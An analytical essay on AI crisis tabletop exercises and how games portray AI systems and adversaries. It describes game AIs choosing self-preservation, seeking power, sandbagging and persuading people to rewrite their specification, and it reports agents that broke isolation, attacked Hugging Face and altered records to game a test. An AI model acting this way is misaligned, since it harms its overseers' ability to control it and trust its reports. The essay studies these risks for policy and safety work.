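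A report on cyber-crisis games, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), has a similar problem. In its Russia game, one security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was behind an attack, while another blamed activist hackers. The less sure players were that a government was responsible, the slower and more tentative their response became. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made players more aggressive, so what a script leaves uncertain seems to matter a good deal.

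The order of the turns in Robot Insurgency favors waiting, because players always learn after giving their advice that the culprit is a rogue AI. A group that wanted to confront China finds that it nearly started a war over something China hadn't done, and the facilitator then asks it to reconsider, while a group that waited for better evidence learns that waiting was wise. If China were guilty in half the runs, some of the patient groups would find that they had given Beijing an extra week to prepare a move against Taiwan.

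Smith and colleagues openly state that the RAND team "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because the danger might be very large. That is a good reason to rehearse the scenario, but the exercise isn't a fair test of how officials weigh two opposite mistakes, since the script exposes only one of them. Writing two versions of the second turn and choosing between them at random would take almost no extra work.

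The instruction that the world is largely unchanged is reasonable over so short a period, and it stops players from inventing a gadget to solve the crisis. But it also makes the contest in Robot Insurgency lopsided, because the attackers are AI agents that can spread through the world's infrastructure, while the defenders have the tools and weaknesses of 2025. Players could hardly avoid concluding that current capabilities were inadequate. In every run, some people saw the imbalance and argued that defending against such attacks would itself require AI.

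The script can be compared with a small real incident, a break-in by OpenAI's own agents that the company disclosed in July 2026. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for the AI community, to complete their test. It is therefore less far-fetched than many people would have thought in spring 2025 that AI agents would attack outside systems on their own initiative. Attribution was much simpler than in the script, however, because OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible. A larger attack by agents with no known owner could still resemble the exercise.

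Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may find that the country has invested in protecting its infrastructure. This would address part of the problem, because RAND could then compare groups that have a capability with groups that only wish for it. If both gave the same advice, the capability might add little, even if many players had asked for it.

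### No one to answer for Beijing

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI. Nobody at the table could tell them whether Beijing would use it. In a one-sided exercise the back channel works because there is no Chinese team to refuse contact. The attacks in the scenario are worldwide, and Chinese leaders might suspect that the agents were American. They might demand access to American models in return for cooperating, or use the confusion to move against Taiwan.

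Two Moonshots has the same gap, because players who recommended an understanding with China never had to negotiate one, and those who wanted to hold China back never saw it retaliate. An expert briefer can answer questions about China, but that is role thinking, which did poorly in Green and Armstrong's experiments.

An opponent who adapts can also change which recommendations are safe. Players in Robot Insurgency thought they would never regret hardening critical infrastructure. In July 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, had members of Congress defend American transport networks against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent kept shifting to whatever they had left exposed, so the hard part of defending against such an opponent is deciding what to leave unprotected.

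RAND can still learn from these exercises which questions officials ask first, what they believe they lack and where they disagree. In two runs of Robot Insurgency, for example, players discussed what civilians should do about the robots around them. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous robots. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment that the country needed to end the crisis. The players did not reach a consensus in either run, and governments benefit from knowing before a crisis that experienced people disagree about this.

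A real committee's decisions are harder to predict. Armstrong's Upjohn role-play suggested that holding an office changes what people decide. RAND's light role-play reduces that pressure by letting players set aside the interests of their office. A former official playing the Treasury secretary may give wiser advice than a serving secretary would feel free to give.

### When the government is partly to blame

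The 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France had a more consistent set of participants, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session playing members of their country's cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario that Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly supported and funded the model's developer.

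In Robot Insurgency the government is a victim, but the European officials had to deal with a danger their own government had helped create. Acting against the developer, a national champion, meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it properly and accepting the political and economic harm that would follow. Few designers make their hosts this uncomfortable, but doing so is a sensible way to counter own-side bias, because players can't blame everything on a foreign enemy.

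The discomfort was part of the script. The exercises show that officials recognise the conflict of interest, but they are weaker evidence of how ministers would resolve it. An official in a closed session can give up a national champion without facing the workers who lose their jobs or press coverage of who funded it.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Governments lose the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer, and any plan that relied on it fails, however well designed. This scenario may be realistic, but it also ensures that controlling a single company will look inadequate.

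Some of the officials' requests followed closely from limits set by the script. They had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT independently and depended on the developer's account of the risks, and they then asked for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercise, does that kind of work for the British government. The request may be sensible, but it would be more convincing if officials could have chosen to trust the developer and been right.

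Another result seems less influenced by the hosts, because Shamir and colleagues reported what the officials did as well as what they said they needed. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding, and afterwards they wanted agreed thresholds for making that decision.

### Breadth instead of realism

RAND justifies the short exercise by arguing that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so a wide range of experience is worth more than a detailed simulation. Smith and colleagues wanted an exercise they could repeat with many different audiences. There is a strong practical argument for this, since a deputy secretary may spare two hours but is unlikely to spare the four days that Marine Corps University's first Ukraine game took. Different professions also notice different problems, so a list of problems improves as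 more kinds of people add to it.

The players were less varied than that argument requires. RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or by its own AI experts. Most of these methods select people who already take the subject seriously. An official who thinks AGI is hype is less likely to accept the invitation, but might well sit on the committee in a real crisis.

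RAND eventually hopes to run individual scenarios often enough to judge which policies are best, but repetition won't correct a mistake in the script, because every run uses the same one. A hundred runs of Robot Insurgency would teach RAND a great deal about what Americans recommend when they can't identify an attacker, without adding anything to what it knows about how China would act.

### Several futures instead of one crisis

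Canada's government has tried a different design, in which participants considered five possible situations in 2030 instead of a single emergency. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a full day. The participants, who received a background paper in advance, included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

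The hosts built these futures from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest future, progress stalls and AI is easier to control than before. In the most dangerous, people have lost control of a superintelligence. The suggested policies differ by future, from promoting AI use to preventing the development of systems that nobody can control. Comparing the futures helps officials see that a good policy for one may be bad for another, which is hard to see when everyone is absorbed in one crisis.

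The hosts' opinions still affected the result. Three of the five futures contain superintelligence, and the suggested response to all three is international cooperation, which CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to promote. The main finding, that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, is close to the reason for holding such a workshop. Participants could at least comment on a draft of the report and object if the hosts had misrepresented the discussion.

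Britain's Government Office for Science also published five AI scenarios in July 2026 for officials to test their policies against, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The G7 may return to tabletop exercises. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October 2026 that the group intended to hold exercises on AI risks as financial services become more digital and more closely linked, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The ministers have not set a date. If the exercises go ahead, each government could play itself, so none would have to guess from a script how its allies would react.

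## How games represent the AI system itself

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the AI is a scripted event. Smith and colleagues wrote the agents' behaviour in advance, and nothing the players advised could make the agents retreat or bargain. Every group therefore faces the same AI and can't learn how it might react to them.

In Intelligence Rising, teams research and use AI, and only the final safety roll decides how the most advanced system behaves. Because that system has no plans of its own, the game can't include a system that behaves well until its makers trust it and then turns on them, a scenario AI safety researchers worry about.

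In the AI Futures Project's game, a human plays the AI, and its goals are drawn at random. A language model could also play the part. One reader of Mowshowitz's *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), a newsletter issue that describes one of these games, thought it a missed opportunity that no AI had played the AIs. Language models already play other roles. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a simulation in which Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's chat model each play their own developer, and CSIS had an AI agent play Beijing. A language model playing the AI would be a real AI system, but far less capable than the one it represented. Its developer will also have trained it to be helpful, and its training text includes a great deal of fiction about rogue machines, so it could make the AI too cooperative or too hostile.

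### A player who rolls for values

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had earlier proposed in *Two AI risk related game design ideas* that players act as AIs whose values and constraints the designers choose. In one version, human overseers can read the AIs' thoughts, so players set off an alarm if they say any word on a forbidden list, which grows during the game. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* (2023) announced a complete game in which several people jointly play one misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the game master plays the humans.

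The AI Futures exercise leaves the AI's values open at the start. Adler began by rolling dice for them and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity. He then played in 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months, during which his character became more capable, including at training still more powerful AIs. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028. Its facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

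The AI's goals can also be a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones, according to the participant who described the Plan A and "Optimal China" games. In "Optimal China", the AI's drawn goals were to seek power within some ethical limits and to follow its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The group used OpenAI's current specification, so the AI gave priority to principles such as human rights, and then to its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt.

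Using a published document was a good decision because it gave the other players a standard to hold the AI player to, and it produced a problem that a designer might not have thought to script.

### Planning for something smarter than the player

Adler admitted that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his, and this limitation matters more as the game goes on. His character gained abilities every round, while he had the same brain and the same half hour. A facilitator can partly compensate by giving the AI better odds, but that doesn't give it a plan no human would think of. Without a correction, the AI will probably be too weak in the later rounds.

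Players do correct for this bias by agreeing on what a superintelligence would have managed. The Real AI's *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, D.C., whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players took a few months to get every server in the world unplugged. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the group largely agreed at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone by manipulating people, hacking, or doing "something we'd never even think of".

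This reasoning has some merit, since a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing a single move. But that confidence rests on the grandmaster's record, and a superintelligence in hiding has no record. A grandmaster who starts without most of the pieces can also lose, and this AI had lost nearly all its hardware. The most important question in the game was whether it could recover, and the players answered it from what they already believed.

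The players did learn something from their own moves. By unplugging everything, they had also switched off the other AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. The account describes this as a handicap, and people could easily miss this trade-off until they had to give the order.

A human player can also contribute ideas that don't require superhuman intelligence. In one AI Futures game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control those successors. People have the same worry about AI, and a misaligned system might well share it. Or it might reason as companies do, and expect a rival's AI to go ahead if it held back. The game can't show which is right, but it led people to consider a question they might not have thought of otherwise.

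In another game the AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever the Western teams tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. Afterwards the AI player explained that the aim had been to ensure a smooth transition. The others learned that they had mistaken a refusal for hostility only because a person had played the AI and could explain the AI's aim, which a script or a dice roll could not have done.

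### What the dice put in

If the AI's goals are drawn at random rather than chosen, players can't infer from the format that the AI is hostile. They have to work out whether to trust it, as real developers would. Adler says that he, the team behind *AI 2027* and many other AI researchers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Another advantage of a random draw is that it reflects this uncertainty, though someone still has to set the odds that the AI's goals are bad.

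Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned AI takes over in 80 per cent of games and an aligned one in 5 per cent. If the designers' dice produce misaligned goals 40 per cent of the time, the overall rate of takeover is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35%.

If the dice produce misaligned goals 70 per cent of the time, it is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 5% = 57.5%.

Takeover rose from about a third of games in the first set to more than half in the second because of a change to a dice table. The players were no worse and the AI was no more capable. The frequency of takeover therefore reflects the designers' opinion about how likely misalignment is, and a report that the AIs won most of the games is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the table.

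Play has more bearing on the other two numbers, the 80 and the 5, because they depend on what people do once the goals are fixed. Organisers who report results should do so separately for each kind of goal, and they would need many games to get precise estimates. If the AI's goals were misaligned 40 per cent of the time, about 12 of 30 games would have a misaligned AI. If it took over in 10 of those 12, the true takeover rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 95 per cent.

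Players sometimes discount a good result as luck. Mowshowitz played the head of OpenAI in a game that ended well, which he attributed to the roll that gave the AI values close to "true morality". He thought misaligned values were far more likely in such a scenario and would have led to a bad ending. He gave the players some credit, since they could still have wasted their luck. The players in Washington, by contrast, shut down every server and still scored their game as a loss. Both judgements may be correct, but it's hard to see what could have happened in either game that would have left these players much less worried about AI than before.

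### One player for a crowd of systems

Rival companies may each run a huge number of copies of a model at once. When one person plays all of them, they can look like a single mind with a single plan. The AI player in "Optimal China" tried to avoid this and often had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict. One reader of the account thought this didn't go far enough. He believed most of an AI's goals will come from its prompt and the software around it, so people should expect thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, not one or even twenty.

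The organisers replied that the game contained thousands or millions of AI factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt. They made up 20 per cent of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The organisers therefore thought it reasonable to treat the world as having between one and four AI factions, plus many minor ones that could cause trouble or give warnings. During one phase the public also had access to the most advanced AIs, but this made little difference to the outcome.

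That is a good answer to the complaint that a game has too few seats. Computing power is very unequally distributed, and a million AIs on a million laptops may count for less than one company's fleet. But the 90 per cent figure comes from the organisers' scenario, not from measurement. The answer also depends on AIs with the same prompt acting together. Copies of one model with the same instructions can still disagree about what to do, duplicate each other's work or fail to find each other.

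Some evidence about this now comes from outside the games. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study how the company's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, from several models, in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

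The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those that agents gave one another while it was active. Many recipients passed on part of the work. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the others.

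This supports the organisers' choice to give one company's AIs to one player. The agents worked towards a common aim without anyone telling them to, even though their developer intended to keep them apart and they did not all run on the same model. The choice therefore distorts a game less than one might have thought before July 2026.

Having one player control every copy of the AI probably still distorts the game. Only a small minority of the agents in the test joined in, and those that did had to ask questions, wait for answers and stop one another from repeating work. A human player who controls every copy can coordinate them without any of this work. The agents also had a reason to cooperate that AIs in general may lack, since many had accidentally received impossible tasks and wanted the same way out. Agents that work for different customers might have much less in common. A facilitator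 could easily represent these limits by dividing control of the AI among two or three players who have to pass notes.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and went ahead. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. Some succeeded on a small scale.

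These agents were not much like the AIs that people play. Adler's character put its own survival first, and the one in "Optimal China" sought power. The agents in July were trying to get a passing grade, and some risked even that to help the group. The incident is good evidence that AI agents will break into another company's systems for a narrow and rather petty reason, but it doesn't support the assumption that a misaligned AI will have a long-term plan to take control.

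It also doesn't refute that assumption. In "Optimal China", the American companies' safety tests missed the misalignment because they mostly looked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI had no intention of committing. An AI that patient would leave investigators little to find, so not having caught one is weak evidence that none will exist. The models in the games are also much more capable than the ones in the incident.

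The designers' range of goals seems wide enough to include something like the July agents. In one AI Futures game, the AI's values combined loyalty to its specification with a short-sighted urge to score well by cheating. A participant called this mix optimistic and doubted the game's realism. Yet of the goals that players have described, the urge to cheat on a score comes closest to what the agents did. If the organisers revise their dice table, they have a case for making that result more likely, and for letting it lead to serious damage even if the AI has no ambition.

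The counts in METR's investigation are more reliable than its account of motives. The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### How persuasive the facilitator lets the AI be

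Since the AI player can't be superhumanly persuasive, someone has to decide whether the president believes the AI. In the AI Futures exercise, the facilitator decides when players disagree. A lot depends on that decision. The participant in "Optimal China" concluded that AIs can in effect take over the world by persuasion early in the game, when they are very good at it but not yet superhuman. Past a certain level of capability, everybody who matters needs an AI adviser, and the AIs exploit any quarrel between the people they advise. They can even persuade people to rewrite the specification, which makes an obedient AI with bad values dangerous. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

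Mowshowitz likewise found that when superhuman persuasion arrived greatly affected his game. At the conference where he played, he met people who thought the best human persuaders were already close to the limit of persuasion. He considered this absurd but couldn't change their minds. A facilitator has to side with one camp or the other, usually within seconds and without saying so. One reader suggested rolling dice to decide when such abilities appear. This would stop one person's opinion from deciding every game the same way, but someone would still have to set the odds, as with the AI's goals.

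Researchers can now supply some of those odds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue about British policy issues with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In a separate test, AI increased charity donations about three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with a group who had an unrelated conversation.

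The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People could barely tell when it was making things up, and false claims were about as strongly correlated with persuasion as true ones.

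The effects had mostly worn off among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the quiet manipulation that players fear. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, about one turn of the AI Futures exercise, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. This shifted support in a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

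The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to influence, 40 per cent never encountered the subject. This can't fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the argument, and it was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

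These experiments support letting an AI win an argument against a skilled human in a text conversation, even when some of its facts are wrong. They don't support letting it slowly and secretly turn a whole population, or treating a person as permanently converted after one good talk. A facilitator could give the AI a sizeable bonus on a decision made the same day and very little on one made several turns later, unless the AI has kept up the pressure. The second half of that rule is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

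The experiments are less useful for judging the president's AI adviser. The covert chatbot was held back by having few openings to persuade, but an AI that a president consults about one crisis all day would have many. But an adviser that argues at length does so in the open, where aides and rival advisers can respond. The participants in the experiments were also members of the public with little at stake and no power to rewrite the AI's specification. The assumption that AI advisers could capture a government remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one to explore in a game if the facilitator tells the players where it came from.

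The July break-in at Hugging Face gives the facilitator a firmer basis for rulings on hacking. But the AI in the Washington game also had to escape and survive a worldwide shutdown. The Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and the agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is weak evidence about an AI trying to stay alive.

Some of the AI takeovers in these games would still have happened if a facilitator had ruled that the AIs were not unusually persuasive. Mowshowitz expected every side to hand its decisions to AIs that merely seemed helpful and aligned, because any side that refused would lose to rivals that didn't.

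## Who plays the adversary: people and language models

Nobody can realistically play a superintelligence, but many people know how the Chinese or Russian government works, and a few have served in one. AI exercises seldom have such people play the adversary. Language models are now a cheaper substitute, and several groups have tested how well they play a government.

### Choosing the people

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) points out that people often confuse red cells with red teams. A red team looks for weaknesses in its own organisation's plans, while the members of a red cell play the adversary and need to know something about it. Most of the handbook's advice on membership is for red teams and applies only partly to red cells. The ministry recommends mixing experts with intelligent people who don't know the subject. It prefers four to eight members, ideally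 six, because smaller teams lack variety and each person contributes less in larger ones.

The ministry cites no studies for these numbers and calls the handbook a practical manual, not an academic treatment. NATO also says it will keep improving its wargaming handbook using feedback and lessons learned. Such guidance reflects what experienced organisers believe works. They may well be right, but that doesn't make "six" a research finding.

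Generalists from the host's own country are the easiest people to recruit. They bring few fixed opinions about the adversary, but where their knowledge runs out they are likely to assume it would act as their own government would. Green and Armstrong's students mostly played people from societies like their own, so their success is weak evidence that a congressional staffer can play a member of China's Politburo well.

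Area specialists know the adversary's institutions, doctrine and past behaviour. The officer who led the red cell in Japan's Pearl Harbor game had been an attaché in Washington, and he made the game difficult for the planners. Hosts need to know whether experts make better players, but the forecasting experiments did not test this, because their experts only thought about the conflicts and did not play them out. Specialists may also come from the small circle that advises the blue team, in which case both teams share the same theory of how Beijing behaves.

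Some hosts combine the two. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Hoover Institution game in which a journalist played a high-ranking Chinese general. Staffers from both American parties and specialists in China policy played the other Chinese leaders in a Washington conference room. Such a group probably knows more about China than a room of AI researchers does, but everyone in it views the Chinese government from a Washington perspective.

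People from the adversary's own country can correct mistakes that an outsider would never notice, but they also bring their own problems. A serving official may just repeat official policy, and an emigrant may have left because they disliked the government. A scholar in Beijing may know little more about the private debates of China's leaders than one in London. Even though Ukrainian officers helped to wargame the 2023 counteroffensive, the planners overrated Ukraine's army.

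There seem to be no published results from an AI exercise in which Chinese officials or scholars played China. We therefore don't know what they would do differently from the mostly Western players who played China as careful about AI in Intelligence Rising.

Chinese experts join other kinds of meetings. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a dialogue funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, with no money from either government. In August 2024 the dialogue produced a glossary of American and Chinese definitions for AI terms in national security. Agreeing on definitions exposes participants much less than deciding, in front of Americans, whether to seize Taiwan's chip factories. A host who can't recruit Chinese players could still ask Chinese scholars to mark anything they find implausible in the role descriptions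 before the game and in the Chinese team's moves afterwards.

### Independence, information and the right to win

Outsiders have no stake in the host's plan, which is the main reason to use them. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that planners may resent outsiders or dismiss them as ignorant, and that an unscrupulous sponsor can use them to discredit someone else's work. It therefore wants a sponsor who is ready to act on unwelcome findings. It also warns that a token challenge can be worse than none, because people gain confidence in a plan that only appears to have survived a test. In Millennium Challenge 2002, for example, the hosts scripted much of the red cell's play and still praised the exercise's realism.

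Keeping the sides apart is harder in a small AI exercise, because the players often know one another, share opinions about AI and leave together afterward. A separate room and a separate briefing are easy to arrange, and the briefing probably matters more. The red cell needs its own briefing because it has to know things the blue team doesn't, such as what its government wants, is hiding and would accept in a deal.

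The red cell must also be free to surprise and beat the blue team, even if the umpires then have to record the defeat and reset the game.

Instructions to the red cell are harder to get right. A player told only to win may take risks that the real government would refuse, but telling the player to be realistic gives the host an excuse to forbid any unwelcome move. A reasonable compromise is to write down the adversary's aims and limits before play and allow any move consistent with them. This advice rests on cases and common sense, because the experiments on role-playing did not compare different instructions to an adversary.

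One technique in the handbook would help with the writing. The host sets out four descriptions of how each side sees itself and how each sees the other. In an AI race exercise, this forces Americans to consider how Beijing sees Washington, which they could easily leave out. But if Americans write all four descriptions, they are still doing role thinking, which has a poor record.

### ChatGPT as Russia

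In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against NATO officers. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game and the prompt it used. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve allied states played their own countries, so the blue team was unusually well suited to its roles. In the scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from its Northern Fleet.

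The game lasted five turns. Each turn, the countries submitted their own priorities and then had thirty minutes to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. Wolfe writes in one passage that the whole game covered about a day and in another that each turn covered about a day.

An off-the-shelf model that Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0" produced one Russian decision each turn, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it. The institute's prompt weighted different parts of the Russian state and gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight. It also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

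The model was a difficult opponent for the officers. It invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, and the allies had to debate how to answer it. When Norway later tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged film footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and sent underwater craft to deter another attempt. The allies then split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

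The model got some details wrong. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention has no provision for one. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia assessed the model's play afterwards. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations, and found the play coherent from turn to turn. Their main complaint was that the model's Russia was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, lashed out, or tried the personal pressure between leaders that they associate with Putin. Its operations also ran without the corruption, shortages and bad information that hamper the real Russian state.

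The institute's instructions probably account for much of this. The penalty encouraged caution. The prompt named Putin's regime as the most important actor but did not describe how Putin takes risks, what he regards as humiliation or when he might overreact. Wolfe also blames the model's training, which she thinks draws it towards reasoned, consensus-style answers. All three explanations are plausible, and separating them would take more than one game. The institute could run the same crisis with and without the penalty, and with and without a profile of Putin.

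Participants also noticed that Russia kept up the pressure almost regardless of what NATO did. The prompt adjusted to events, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after NATO used force. Such small changes made little difference to the model's behaviour, so in this respect the live opponent was closer to a scripted one than it appeared.

The briefing may also have been a problem. The model received the same deliberately incomplete scenario as the NATO players, who had to work out whether the platform was civilian, commercial or military. The real Russian government would know the platform's purpose. Reviewers complained that the model seemed to lack a goal, and cited its proposal for a UN-hosted environmental conference, which produced no result. Russian generals given the same briefing might also have played without a clear goal.

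The verdict of "too rational" also needs some caution, because nobody compared the model with real Russian officials or with a human red cell in the same crisis. The reviewers know Russia well, and Moscow has made public nuclear threats, but the model was judged against what Western specialists and NATO officers expect of Russia. A more dramatic adversary is not necessarily a more accurate one. In Marine Corps University's 2022 game, for example, the person playing Putin made a bold move towards Odesa that ran against Russia's announced strategy.

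The game shows that an older model with a fairly simple prompt could keep fifteen officers busy and divide them, but not whether the model played Russia better or worse than people would have. To test that, the institute could have had a human red cell respond to the same NATO moves, then asked the experts to judge both sets of Russian decisions without knowing who had made them.

### Language models compared with experts

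The idea of a software red cell dates back at least to the 1980s, when RAND built a system that could use either human or computer players. According to *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), early American military attempts to replace people with computer models led to more "rational" play but also to more use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to people and to language models. The 214 human participants had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and were divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between a carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to respond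 to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o take the role of the same American teams. For each game, a single model wrote out a discussion among six imaginary players and chose their actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate how closely the models matched the humans, because a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily miss a small one.

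Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats. It was even more likely to fire when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when Lamparth and colleagues told the model that the players should. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". They also tried describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams did.

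All three models are now obsolete, so their particular preferences are only of historical interest. They also played the American side, while China followed a script, so the study didn't test a model as an adversary. Hosts may still find its check worth repeating on any new model. If a model plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way, there is little reason to trust that it will play Beijing differently from Washington.

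### Snow Globe and the power of a persona

Other researchers found that a persona, a written description of the character a model should play, can greatly change how the model plays. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which either people or language models can be the players and the white cell. Hogan and Brennen built it at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Unlike the Lamparth game, Snow Globe has no menu of actions. Players write what they want to do, and a model can write what happens next.

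In one test, models led two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that wanted the same province. Hogan and Brennen made each leader either a dove, who would avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, who would fight if necessary. They ran each pairing 20 times. Two doves went to war once, a dove and a hawk 4 times, and two hawks 14 times.

This result is compatible with that of Lamparth and colleagues, although Hogan and Brennen present the two as a contrast. The studies changed different things. Lamparth and colleagues described the temperament of the people on a team and left the president's aims alone. Hogan and Brennen rewrote the aims, and a hawk's instructions mentioned starting a war, so it isn't surprising that the model started more wars. Together, the results suggest that hosts should worry most about the line in the prompt that describes what the adversary wants. Changing that line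 raised the war rate from 5 per cent to 70 per cent, and hosts will usually write it to match their own opinion of the adversary.

The CIA has since worked with In-Q-Tel on games that use the system. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in April 2025, in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. The assistants advised the human players, so this was not a test of an AI adversary. The players could choose among characters such as a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Strategist. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters of those who answered said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Presumably not all six answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

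All the respondents also agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". This reflects their trust in it, but the game, which used fictional names for its countries, did not measure accuracy.

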